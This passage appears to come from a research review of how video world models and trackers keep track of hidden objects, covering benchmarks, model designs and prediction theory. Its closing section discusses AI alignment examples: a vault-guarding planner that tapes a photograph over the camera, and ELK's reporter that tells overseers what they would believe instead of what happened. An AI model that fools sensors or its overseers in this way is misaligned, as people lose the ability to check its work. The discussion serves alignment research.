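The target may also have stayed in view. Zhou and colleagues do not report checking that it went out of sight in these 60 cases. In STEVO-Bench, LingBot-World hid the process in only 36% of clips, and in WRBench its target returned in a way that could be judged in about 6%. Its camera turned away almost every time in WorldMemBench's static scenes, but Ma and colleagues found that models often lose control of the camera when something is happening. If that kept the target in view here, the high score would mainly measure how well LingBot-World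 draws a process it is showing in full. Running WRBench's gate on the 60 clips would show whether the target went out of sight.

Zhou and colleagues also found that objects tended to look less like the original after repeated returns. They had the camera turn away and back three times, and scored how closely an object resembled its first appearance on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in clips where tracking confirmed that the object had left and returned each time, the score fell by an average of 0.16 between the first return and the third.

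### Is the generator just failing to follow instructions?

A clip can test whether a generator keeps track of a hidden process only if the process starts and is then hidden. Ma and colleagues say they leave out clips that fail either condition, but their published percentages seem to cover nearly all the clips. CogVideoX hid the process in 22% of clips, which is at most 50 of 225 if it made one clip per task. Even one success among those clips would give a success rate of at least 2%, but the reported rate is 0.5%.

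Counting only fair tests makes little difference to the best generators. Veo 3 hid the process in 82% of clips and carried out the starting action in 88%. If the two were independent, about 72% of its clips would be fair tests, and it would succeed on 12% of those, compared with 8.7% of all clips. Weaker generators such as CogVideoX may score low mostly because they can't produce the curtain. The camera-controlled models would still score zero, although the number of fair tests behind that score varies widely.

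WRBench's gate checks whether the target leaves view and returns, but not whether the event began. Lu and colleagues describe a clip in which someone should sit down while out of view but is still standing when the camera comes back. The generator may have lost track of the action or never started to draw it. STEVO-Bench and WorldMemBench check that the event began, so failures on them are easier to interpret in this respect.

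Leaving out invalid clips can inflate the score of a model that rarely attempts the test. *MBench* (2026), another memory benchmark, excludes clips in which the required exit and return never happen, but lowers the model's overall score if too few clips are valid. In one example, a woman should leave an office and come back. *MBench* counts a clip in which she leaves, even though her appearance changes somewhat, and excludes a better-looking one in which she never leaves. Because a single combined score hides which problem a model has, it is more informative to report the score on valid clips and the number of valid clips separately, as Zhou and colleagues do. HY-WorldPlay's high score of 0.93, for example, comes from only 19 processes, probably the easiest ones for that model.

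### Can automated judges recognise a wrong ending?

In *World Observer*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026) object that judges based on multimodal language models mainly assess whether a video looks plausible. A car that comes back into view may look natural even if it is in a place it could not have reached. Such judges do catch some mismatches. In STEVO-Bench, the judge rejected a clip in which a fixed shower head reappeared as a handheld one with a hose.

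Ma and colleagues compared their judge with three people on 180 clips. On whether the process had moved forward, the judge agreed with a person 80% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 75% of the time. The 80% figure overstates the judge's reliability, because most hidden processes do not move forward, so a judge that always answered "no" would also often agree with a person. On a measure that gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases, the judge scores 0.64 and people score 0.62, where guessing would score 0.50. The judge is therefore about as good as a person at a task on which people often disagree. It is reliable enough to detect a large difference between hidden and visible processes, but not to rank Veo 3 above Sora 2 Pro.

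The other checks against human judgment vary in how much they prove:

- For WRBench, people compared pairs of clips. On the target's state on return, the automated score pointed the opposite way in only 8 of 136 pairs.
- For MemoBench, people and the judge gave the same answers to 93% of questions, but about the reference clips, in which everything goes right. This doesn't show that the judge can recognise mistakes in generated ones.
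- For WorldMemBench, human and automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. Both gave zero to any process they thought had not started, so agreement about the start may account for much of this.

Choi and colleagues avoid the problem for moving objects by measuring positions. They use one program to outline each object and another to estimate its distance from the camera, which together give its location in three dimensions. They then calculate how far and in which direction the object moved while out of view. They compare that movement with the movement in a reference video and, separately, with the object's motion before it left view. They also report how often objects leave and return as they should.

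These measurements distinguish several failures that a judge might confuse. An object can stay in the same place in the frame as the camera turns, disappear for good, reappear where it was last seen, or reappear somewhere plausible that does not follow from its earlier motion. But the measurements apply only to movement, so changes such as butter melting in place still need a judge.

### Could the generator work out the ending from the prompt?

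Lu and colleagues' prompts name an event without describing the final scene, but the event can imply that scene. If the prompt says that a cat jumps onto a bed, a generator could show the cat there at the end of the clip without having kept any record of it in between. Similarly, a generator could predict that the butter will melt from just the first image and the word "burning" in the prompt.

STEVO-Bench partly addresses this objection by comparing the process just before it is hidden with the process just after it reappears. A burning match should be shorter when it reappears, so a generic picture of a burning match is not enough. But any shorter match would pass, no matter how fast it was burning before it was hidden. MemoBench's reference endings are more specific, but the generator never receives the part of the recording it would need to predict them exactly.

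Choi and colleagues come closer to what is needed by comparing an object's hidden movement with its motion before it left view. If the hidden movement matches the reference, which follows the prompt, but not the object's earlier motion, the generator probably made up a return that fits the prompt instead of continuing what it had drawn.

A more direct test would use minimal pairs. Two opening clips could show a ball rolling towards a screen, slowly in one and quickly in the other, followed by the same prompt and the same delay. A generator that tracks the ball should put it in different places when the screen lifts, and it could not work out those places from the prompt alone. The same is true of the box-swapping task by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, because only the supplied frames show which object went into which box. STEVO-Bench and MemoBench start from a single image, which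 can't show how fast anything is moving.

For now, this objection matters more for the successes than for the failures. The prompt and first image often contain enough information to work out the ending, yet the generators still tend to leave the butter unmelted. If future models start to pass these tests, researchers will need minimal pairs to tell whether the models followed the hidden process or only learned how such scenes usually end.

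## What makes a model keep hidden objects?

Researchers have tried to make models keep track of hidden objects by building persistence into the program, giving a generator a memory or a list of facts, or changing only the training videos. The methods differ mainly in how much someone has to specify in advance.

### Building objects in

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presents ADEPT, a model designed to treat objects as lasting things. A recognition network finds the objects in each frame and approximates each one as a thin slab if it looks like a screen and as an ellipsoid otherwise. ADEPT maintains a set of guesses about the whole scene, called particles. At every step, a physics simulator moves the objects in each particle forward, including any that are hidden. ADEPT then gives more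 weight to the particles that fit the next frame, copies them, and drops those that don't fit.

The particles approximate a belief state. In the earlier example of the half-lifted screen, 300 of 1,000 particles would have the ball on the left, 300 on the right and 400 gone. Seeing the bare table on the left eliminates the first 300, which leaves the ball on the right in 300 of the remaining 700, the same 43% that Bayes' rule gave.

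An ordinary simulator never makes an object vanish, so a missing ball would contradict every particle at once. Smith and colleagues therefore let objects appear, disappear or change velocity at random, with a very low probability. That probability controls how firmly ADEPT expects hidden objects to stay, and it was built in rather than learned from video. They tested ADEPT on eight scenarios adapted from infant studies, including the rotating screen. It was the only model to tell violations from controls better than chance in all eight, and it did about as well as people. This shows that building in permanence and solidity is enough to pass such tests, but it doesn't show that a network can learn these assumptions.

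PLATO, a DeepMind model from 2022, is given a mask for each object in each frame, so it learned how objects behave but not how to find them. It compresses each object into its own code and predicts the next codes from the earlier ones. Its surprise was reliably higher for impossible videos on all five principles in its test, including permanence and solidity. Versions that compressed the whole scene into a single code did much worse, and even one with more parameters beat chance on only two of the five. The possible and impossible videos contained the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a system could not pass by adding up changes from one frame to the next, as Ghorbani's readout did on IntPhys.

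However, the masks also track each object from one frame to the next, so when a ball comes out from behind a screen, PLATO does not have to work out that it is the same ball. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023) argues that PLATO therefore sidestepped the challenge of learning object permanence.

### One step of Loci-Looped

Traub and colleagues' own model, Loci-Looped, receives no masks, only the video and a picture of the empty background. It has a number of slots, each of which learns to describe one object. A slot holds a "what" code for the object's shape and surface and a "where" code for its position and size. Each update has six parts:

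1. The model starts with a prediction of each slot's codes, made at the previous step.
2. An encoder processes the new frame and produces observed codes for each slot.
3. The model estimates how much of each object is hidden, as 1 minus the visible area divided by the full area.
4. A small network compares the observed and predicted states and sets a gate, α, between 0 and 1 for each code.
5. The model blends the two: new code = α × observed code + (1 − α) × predicted code.
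6. Another network predicts the next codes from the blended ones, and a decoder draws the next frame from them. The error in this drawing is the main training signal.

Suppose a ball moves 3 pixels per step and was last seen at pixel 40, so the model predicts 43. The ball is now behind a screen, and the encoder produces a meaningless reading of 31. The slot moves to 31 if α is 1, to 37 if α is 0.5, and to 43 if α is 0. If α stays at 0 for a total of ten steps, the slot reaches 70, where the ball should be.

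A Kalman filter blends predictions and observations in a similar way, but calculates the weight from explicit estimates of uncertainty. Loci-Looped instead learns when to open the gate, and a small penalty for each opening encourages it to rely on its own predictions. The previous version always passed its predictions back through the encoder, which disrupted them when an object was fully hidden. Traub and colleagues also removed that version's training term that directly rewarded keeping hidden objects. Loci-Looped can still learn to keep them, because objects in the training videos come out from behind others, and the model would draw the wrong frame if a slot had lost its object.

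Loci-Looped followed hidden objects better than three comparison models, and its measured surprise rose when an object failed to reappear. But it learned from 1,000 synthetic videos in which objects move in a straight line at constant speed, the easiest motion to predict. Each of its slots also holds only one estimate, whereas ADEPT's particles can represent several possibilities at once, such as a ball that is probably on the right but may be gone.

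### Trackers that learn from labels

In a simulated video, the exact position of a hidden object is known, so a tracker can learn from it directly. Shamsian and colleagues trained OPNet this way. OPNet receives boxes around the visible objects and passes them through two recurrent networks. The first chooses which object to follow, so it can switch from a ball to the cone covering it, and the second works out the target's exact location. The training labels give the target's true position in every frame, even when it is hidden. Their dataset, LA-CATER, has 13,998 videos, according to *Improving Object Permanence using Agent Actions and Reasoning* (2021).

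Shamsian and colleagues report that OPNet was significantly better than other methods on contained and carried targets. This does not hold for carried targets when OPNet is compared with their own nearest-object rule, described earlier. *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (2021) reports an overlap of 56.04% for OPNet on these targets, less than 0.2 points above the rule's. Training on thousands of labelled videos therefore gave OPNet almost no advantage over the rule in the situation that most requires reasoning about containers. The 2021 paper's system instead attaches the target to its container whenever the dataset's annotations record a "contain" action. The target then moves with the container, but the system relies on those annotations to identify the action.

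A video may not contain enough information to determine exactly where an object is behind a large screen. In *Tracking through Containers and Occluders in the Wild*, Van Hoorick, Tokmakov and colleagues therefore ask models for three outlines in each frame: the target, the frontmost object hiding it and the outermost container around it. A model that can't locate a ball precisely can still identify the cup it is in, which may be all that a robot needs. For their benchmark, TCOW, they train models on simulated scenes of colliding objects and test them partly on real video, including cup games. The models did surprisingly well in some settings, but Van Hoorick and colleagues conclude that trackers still fall considerably short of a true notion of object permanence.

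### Memories that restore an old view

Video generators usually have no list of objects, so many designs give them access to earlier frames instead. When the camera turns back to a place, a retrieval module finds stored views that overlap with the new one, and the generator uses them as a guide. *WorldCrafter* (2026) selects the stored frames that best cover the current camera view and compresses them into a 3D representation of the scene. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) trains the generator itself to choose when to retrieve earlier views and which ones to use.

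A model may store the past but be unable to use it. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* reports that when a generated video runs longer than those in training, the labels marking each stored item's position in time move outside the range the model learned to handle. In the model tested, compressing the old content gave the same results as keeping only a window of recent frames.

Even perfect retrieval can only keep objects where they were last seen. This helps on a test such as *SceneMemBench* (2026), which measures whether generators recover scenes they showed earlier, but it isn't enough for subjects that move. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Out of Sight but Not Out of Mind* that existing methods tend to freeze or distort such subjects. Their alternative, HyDRA, combines neighbouring frames before storing them, so that each stored item carries some information about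 motion. They trained it on 59,225 rendered clips in which people and animals leave the picture and return. HyDRA kept moving subjects more consistent than earlier methods did, but the generator still has to infer the hidden part of the path when the subject returns.

### Generators that keep the hidden part running

Other designs keep updating hidden objects while the camera points elsewhere. FloWM's moving map does this for simple blocks, and *Beyond Pixel Histories* proposes a generator that simulates a changing three-dimensional scene and draws each frame from it. *LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) handles the background and moving figures separately. It stores the static background as a cloud of points in space. When it detects a person or animal, it places a virtual camera there, called a monitor. After the user's camera turns away, a video model continues the scene from the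 monitor's viewpoint. When the user looks back, the system inserts the updated figure into the background.

LiveWorld was tested on 400 sequences of about 16 seconds each, in which the camera repeatedly turns away and returns. A vision-language model checked whether the figure had followed a written script.

| System | Script followed, first return (%) | Script followed, second return (%) |
|---|---|---|
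| LiveWorld | 59.1 | 54.6 |
| LiveWorld without hidden updates | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| Hunyuan-GameCraft | 20.1 | 10.3 |
| Spatia | 19.2 | 14.7 |

Removing the hidden updates lowers the score by about 40 points, which is good evidence that running the hidden scene separately helps. But the monitor receives a text prompt describing what the figure will do while it is out of sight. LiveWorld therefore shows that a system can carry out a scripted event off-screen and display the result at the right time. It doesn't show that the system can infer from earlier frames what would have happened. Its large advantage in placing returning figures is also hard to interpret, because Duan and colleagues measure how far each figure is from where the monitor itself predicted it would be. The system runs at most three monitors and drops the most distant one when it needs another. In a harder test with two simultaneous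 events, people judged both events successful in 26% of cases with the hidden updates and in none without them.

The World Observer system by Choi and colleagues avoids much of the problem by continuing to generate the object when it is outside the user's view. It produces the ordinary view that the user sees together with a lower-resolution 360-degree panorama, and the two videos exchange information at every moment. A car that leaves the ordinary view stays in the panorama, so when it returns, the generator can copy its current position instead of inferring it from an old frame. The table shows results on synthetic street scenes, where higher scores are better.

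| Version | Left and returned as it should | Hidden motion matches reference | Hidden motion matches earlier motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panorama generated | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| One panorama | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Two panoramas | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Objects came back more often without the panorama than with one, but their movement while hidden was less accurate. Because a single panorama can't show what is behind a building, the researchers also tried two at different locations. This brought more objects back but made their hidden motion less consistent with how they had been moving. The method also needs a panorama of the scene to start with, and these tests used clips of only 77 frames, short enough for the model to process at once.

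### Storing facts and running rules

Some hidden facts never appear in any view. Whether a locked chest opens may depend on a key in the player's pocket. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *State World Models*, store such facts as values in a program and use the video model only to draw the result. A coding agent first writes the list of values, the possible actions and the rules. After that, each turn has four steps:

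1. The user chooses an action, such as opening the chest.
2. The program applies its rules to the stored values, decides what happens and updates the values.
3. It turns the outcome into a detailed instruction, with a rough 3D preview of the scene, and an unmodified video model generates the clip.
4. A vision-language model watches the clip and suggests further updates, which the program accepts only if they are compatible with the rules.

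If the program determines that the chest stays locked but the clip shows it opening, the program records a drawing error and keeps the chest locked. The state therefore remains correct under the rules.

The WorldState-Bench benchmark has 50 cases. Each case has two runs with the same first frame, action and rules, but one hidden value differs, so the runs should end differently. For example, the chest should open in the run where the player has the key and stay shut in the run where the player doesn't. A case counts as correct only if both endings are right, so a video model that always shows the chest opening fails every such case even though half its clips are right.

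The researchers tested 11 video models without the program. The best two, Wan 2.2 and MiniMax-H3, got 32% of cases right. HY-WorldPlay, which was very good at keeping scenes unchanged in earlier tests, got none right. The table shows how MiniMax-H3 improved with more help. The stricter score also requires that the wrong ending never appears in either clip.

| What MiniMax-H3 receives | Both endings right (%) | Stricter score (%) |
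|---|---|---|
| Rule and hidden value in the prompt | 32 | – |
| Required ending also spelled out | 64 | 4 |
| Full system | 92 | 90 |

MiniMax-H3 scored 32% because it got both endings right in 16 of the 50 cases. It got 66 of the 100 clips right overall. Those 16 cases account for 32 of them, so the other 34 correct clips must come from the remaining 34 cases, one from each. The judge also recorded no difference between the two endings in those 34 cases. In these cases, MiniMax-H3 apparently produced the same ending whatever the hidden value was, even though the prompt stated the value.

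The benchmark tests whether a model can draw the consequences of a fact stated in the prompt, not whether it can remember that fact. Many models can't draw them. In principle, a generator could therefore fail the earlier tests of hidden processes by drawing the wrong ending even though it kept the right state. The 92% score also measures drawing, because the program works out each outcome with the same rules that define the correct answer. The approach suits games, where the designer decides what is true. To follow a real ball behind a screen, the program would also need a reliable way to get its stored values from video, and someone would have to identify every relevant value beforehand.

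### Training on hidden objects

The remaining option is to keep the model's design and train it on many more examples of hidden objects. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the box-swapping task described earlier, built a collection called WROP to do this. Its 150 scene generators, 90 for permanence and 60 for solidity, each produce 10,000 samples with varied colours, lighting and layouts, for a total of 1.5 million. The key event always happens in the part that the model has to generate. In one scene, three identical cups stand on a turntable, with a ball under the front one. After the turntable makes half a turn, the correct cup to lift is the one now at the back.

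The researchers trained a 16-billion-parameter model, PWM-WROP, on this collection and compared it with 13 others on a 300-question exam. Twenty people saw the opening of a scene and two anonymous continuations, and chose the better one or called them about the same. The researchers turned 361 such judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with an average of 1500. PWM-WROP scored 1679.5, third overall and first among the four models that directly continue a video. The next of these, Grok Imagine, scored 1457. A rating difference d corresponds to an expected win rate of

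1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so PWM-WROP should win about 78% of comparisons with Grok Imagine. It did this with a much lower native resolution than its rivals, so sharper pictures can't explain its lead. On the turntable scene, it lifted the right cup, while the higher-resolution Seedance 2.5 lifted the one that had moved to the front.

A preference rating is still weak evidence of how often a model keeps hidden objects. The raters considered permanence together with natural motion and agreement with the text, so a clip could win for its smooth movement even if an object had vanished. Ratings are also relative, so one model would come first even if every model lost the ball most of the time. Seven of the 14 models repaint the input video frame by frame, which makes it difficult for them to show anything that happens after that video, whatever they retain about the object. WROP includes the true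 position of every object in every frame, so researchers could also report how often the right object reappears in the right place, which would be much more informative.

The ranking also doesn't show how much the training helped. The exam scenes come from the same 150 generators as the training scenes, which gave PWM-WROP an advantage none of the other models had. The study didn't rate Cosmos3-Nano, the model PWM-WROP started from, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in design may explain part of the gap. The results by scene type do suggest that PWM-WROP learned something specific to hidden objects. It ranked first when a moving screen hid stationary objects and third for moving objects and for containers, but eighth for collisions. These rankings are based on only 36 to 96 judgments per scene type, shared among 14 models.

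WROP may also teach a fixed assumption that hidden objects never leave, as Xie and Alanwar's box training may have done. When a screen moves away in its scenes, the objects behind it are always unchanged. Testing PWM-WROP on scenes where someone visibly removes the object would show whether it has learned this assumption.

### Do better hidden states lead to better actions?

*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measures success at a task, while most of these studies score pictures or positions. In the task, Occluded Push, a simulated robot arm has to push an object to a goal, and the object may be hidden behind something. When it is hidden, the camera image can look the same whether a push hit or missed it. A planner uses the model to predict the results of 512 possible action sequences, carries out the first step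 of the best one and then plans again. If the model predicts nearly the same future after a hit as after a miss, the planner has no good basis for choosing between them.

Zhou and Zhang address this by changing how the model is trained. From one starting point, they try many action sequences in the simulator and record how each affects the hidden object. They train the model to keep its predicted futures distinct when the outcomes differ, even if the images look alike. Their method's success rate on Occluded Push was 74.6%, compared with 65.1% for the best existing method, a difference much larger than the variation between training runs.

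They also measured how well each model separates outcomes. The score is the probability that two plans with different results lie further apart in the model's imagined future than two plans with the same result, so guessing would give 0.5. The best existing methods scored about 0.7 and the new one scored 0.84. Across the five existing methods, this score had a correlation of 0.94 with success on Occluded Push. But five methods are very few, and they differ in other ways that could affect both numbers, such as whether they learn to predict rewards.

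A more serious problem is that the new model learned from labels giving the hidden object's true position, which the other methods did not have. The labels alone probably don't account for the whole gain. When the researchers kept them but left out the training pairs that look alike and end differently, success fell to 67.5%, only 2.4 points above the best existing method. But the labels also add the most information in those pairs. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they have not trained an existing method with the same labels, which is needed to separate the two effects. They also don't report how accurately each model located the hidden object, so the evidence linking tracking to successful pushing is indirect.

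## Why does a goal about a real object depend on hidden state?

A planner that scores only predicted images would struggle with Zhou and Zhang's pushing task, where a hit and a miss can look the same. The same problem arises whenever people give an AI system a goal about a real object, because the system may have only images of it. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often illustrate this with a diamond in a vault.

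### Two goals for one vault

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond while the owner watches through a camera. The system could have the goal that the diamond is in the vault, or the goal that the camera shows a diamond. Write U(s) for how good a hidden state s is, and R(o) for how good an observation o looks. A planner with the diamond goal scores a plan by

Σ p(s | h, plan) × U(s),

where h is the history so far and the sum runs over the states the plan might lead to. A planner with the camera goal uses

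Σ p(o | h, plan) × R(o).

Here are two plans with made-up probabilities.

| Plan | Diamond in the vault | Camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0.40 | 0.99 |

A planner would choose to lock the door under the diamond goal and to use the photograph under the camera goal. The two goals usually lead to the same plan, because the ordinary way to get a diamond on camera is to keep it in the vault. They lead to different plans once the planner considers a way to change the picture without protecting the diamond, and a planner that searches more plans is more likely to find one.

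Only the first sum, for the diamond goal, requires probabilities for hidden states. If a model only predicts footage, the planner can calculate the second sum but not the first.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most human goals are like the diamond goal. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. Wentworth calls these latent variables, meaning variables in a person's model of the world that the person does not observe directly. People care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone whose friend vanished ten years ago may want the friend to be happy, even if they will never find out.

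Wentworth describes an AI that tries to learn a person's values by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. If a mass killing happens in a distant country, most pictures of that world will not show it. The person ranks a world lower only if the killing appears in news coverage, so the AI may learn that they prefer killings to stay out of the news.

The variables that people care about belong to their own models of the world, so telling an AI to use the true state of the world is not enough. For example, a person may care whether ghosts are happy, but an accurate model of the world probably contains nothing corresponding to a ghost. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another model of it corresponds to the variables in a person's model. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits its mistakes and may predict badly, while an AI with a better model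 may have no variable that matches what the person values.

A diamond is an easier case than a ghost, since it exists and people broadly agree on what it is. Current language models use the word "diamond" correctly, which is good evidence that they have some representation of diamonds. But having that representation doesn't make a planner's goal refer to it. If the owner rewards a system whenever the footage looks right, the system can represent exactly what the owner wanted and still choose the photograph.

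### A theft that leaves the footage unchanged

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, develop the vault example in detail. Their imaginary system, the SmartVault, has many sensors and moving parts, and it chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A predictor receives the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects.
2. Another model, trained on human ratings of such videos, judges how good the predicted footage looks.
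3. A search tries many action sequences and carries out the one with the best rating.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The owner could install more cameras, but the search would favour sequences that look good on all of them, including some in which the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask the predictor what is really happening.

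A reporter is a readout added to the predictor. It uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answer. At least two different reporters would answer every training question correctly.

The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they are on the pedestal. The human simulator instead works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

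| Scene | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | "still there" | "still there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | yes | "gone" | "gone" |
| A thief swaps it and the footage looks normal | no | "gone" | "still there" |

The two reporters have the same training error, so the data cannot determine which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the more natural solution, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and they do not claim that training will produce the human simulator. But whenever a human labels a training scene wrongly, training penalizes the translator for answering correctly and not the simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

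Better labels help only up to a point. Someone could swap the diamond in a way that fools other people and then label the video truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get this scene wrong. A reporter that simulates a very careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human might think of, would get it right but still miss a trick beyond human understanding. If AI assistants help improve the labels, the same problem remains for tricks that people with assistants can't understand. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any training method that might produce such a reporter. An engineer who only needs a method that usually works could reasonably be less strict.

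The vault poses the same problem as a hidden-object test. The footage is the same before and after a perfect swap, just as the visible frames are the same with or without a ball behind the screen. In the test, the screen is eventually lowered, but the vault's owner may never get to see whether the real object is still there, and the system's own actions may prevent it.

The vault example assumes that the predictor has a state for the diamond that a direct translator could read. If a model drops a hidden object from its predictions within a fraction of a second, as V-JEPA 2 usually did, the translator may have very little to translate. If the predictor does keep the object, telling the two reporters apart requires scenes in which the model has evidence that a human observer lacks.

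### Can a goal attach to something the model does not represent?

One can argue that a planner cannot pursue a goal about a hidden object if its model has no variable for that object. Suppose the model turns a history h into an internal state z = φ(h), and the planner uses nothing but z. In history h₁ the diamond is still in the vault, and in h₂ it has gone. If φ(h₁) = φ(h₂), then

U(φ(h₁)) = U(φ(h₂))

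for any goal U that someone might define on the internal state. The planner has to treat the two situations alike, however carefully the designer specifies the goal.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to all the information available to the planner. A system can have that information without keeping a ready-made variable for the diamond.

For example, the system might work out where the diamond is only when it needs to answer a question about it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests for this in language models, including CodeLlama-13B, that read about the changing contents of several boxes. The models did not seem to keep an up-to-date record of every box as they read. Probes could tell which objects the text had mentioned, but this information was not organised by box. The models worked out what was in a particular box when they reached a question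 about it. A researcher who looked for a "contents of box 3" variable before the question might have found none, even though the model could then answer correctly.

In Wentworth's account of human values, a person can value the happiness of strangers they have never thought about, and fill in that part of their model only when a decision affects it. A planner could likewise infer where the diamond is for each plan it considers. This works only if the evidence is still available. A language model can use any text still in its context, but a video model with a short context window may no longer have the frames that show the theft.

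The variable might also be in another component. In the *State World Models* system, a goal about the player's key could refer to the program, even though the video model stores nothing about the key. Xie and Alanwar's closed box is less encouraging, because V-JEPA 2's predictor left out a ball that its encoder had represented. A planner has to compare what will happen to the ball under different actions, so representing the ball's current position won't help much if the prediction omits the ball at the next step.

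Even when a model has the information, attaching a goal to it may be hard. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests interpretability methods that try to isolate known concepts inside a model. The features they found usually responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. A goal attached to a single "diamond" feature might therefore cover only part of what the model represents about the diamond, and pursuing that goal might change other things too.

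A planner therefore needs enough retained evidence to work out where the diamond is and a way to predict how each action would change its location, but it doesn't need a single variable for the diamond.

### What prediction does not require

A belief state would meet this need. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that a system with an exact belief state can compute the best action for any reward defined on the hidden state, provided it knows how states change and produce observations and rewards. Kim also stresses that a state sufficient for predicting observations may not be sufficient for choosing actions.

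Suppose the vault contains the real diamond, a fake that looks identical, or nothing, and that the contents no longer change. A camera may have recorded either of two histories. In one, nothing happens overnight, and in the other, a visitor picks up the diamond, reaches into a pocket and puts a stone back.

| History | Real | Fake | Empty | Chance that the camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
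| Quiet night | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Suspicious visitor | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An owner who wants the real diamond should react very differently to these histories. But if the camera is the only source of observations, the histories lead to the same predictions. A model that treats them alike and a model that remembers the visitor both have an expected error of 0.325 nats on the next look, so training on prediction error alone favors neither.

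Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, describe a kind of model that makes this limit easy to see. It replaces probabilities for hidden states with probabilities for tests, where a test is a sequence of actions and observations such as "look, see a diamond". The model's state is a list

p(h) = [P(t₁ | h), P(t₂ | h), …, P(t_q | h)],

with the tests chosen so that these probabilities determine the probability of every other test. Littman and colleagues proved that if a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states can describe an environment, a linear model of this kind needs no more tests than that process has hidden states.

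Their proof gives each test an outcome vector, which lists the probability of its observations starting from each hidden state. A test adds something new only if its vector is not a weighted sum of the vectors already in the list. With the vault's states in the order real, fake, empty, the vectors are:

- Look and see a diamond: (1, 1, 0)
- Look and see nothing: (0, 0, 1)

Looking again adds no new information, so two tests are enough to predict everything the camera could show, even though there are three hidden states. Both histories give the same list, [0.9, 0.1], so the list can't distinguish a real diamond from a fake, although no prediction has become less accurate.

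Now suppose a guard can also weigh the stone, and the fake has the wrong weight. The test "weigh it and get the right weight" has the vector (1, 0, 0), which is not a weighted sum of the other two. The model therefore needs a third probability, which is 0.9 after the quiet night and 0.1 after the visitor. With this extra action, the model has to distinguish the real stone from the fake, as the owner wants, to predict test results correctly.

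The guards in the training data also have to weigh stones that might be fake. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that giving a model actions as input is informative only to the extent that the training data contain different actions in the same state. If guards weigh only stones they already know to be real, the model may learn that a stone on the scales always has the right weight. The paper's analysis of when a model can recover the true state also assumes that every observation contains the full state in some encoded form, which is not the case when a screen hides an object or a fake looks identical to the real stone.

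### How much will a trained model throw away?

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, work out the least information about the past needed to predict the future as well as possible. They group two histories into the same "causal state" exactly when both give the same probabilities for all possible futures. They prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does. They also prove that no equally accurate predictor can use a simpler set of states, and that any predictor that is as accurate and as simple must use essentially the same grouping.

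If a camera is the only sensor in the vault, the quiet night and the night with the visitor belong to the same causal state, because both lead to the same predictions about future footage. The perfect predictor that uses the least memory therefore keeps no information about the swap, even though the camera recorded the visitor's hand going into the pocket.

How a model groups histories depends on how far ahead it has to predict. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a predictor that only has to cover a limited stretch of the future can merge histories whose futures differ only after that stretch. Training on separate three-second clips, like V-JEPA's, therefore doesn't reward a model for remembering a ball that stays behind a screen for ten seconds. Training on longer clips would, but it would not help with a perfect fake that nobody ever examines.

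*Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) describes a training objective that penalizes the model for how much information it stores about the past. Remembering the swap increases that penalty and brings no benefit, so training favors discarding that memory. Without the penalty, a model might keep the memory by accident, or because similar memories were useful elsewhere.

Experimental evidence suggests that models keep more information than they need for their next prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on a sequence built from two random bits followed by a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the model needs to remember it to predict the third. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction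 for the next bit.

The transformer represented these belief states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues recovered the full pattern only when they combined the activity of all the layers, so a probe on the final layer alone would have missed part of it. These results are consistent with the limit, because the belief states imply different predictions further ahead. The results suggest that a model can learn to remember a hidden ball when its training data include the reveal.

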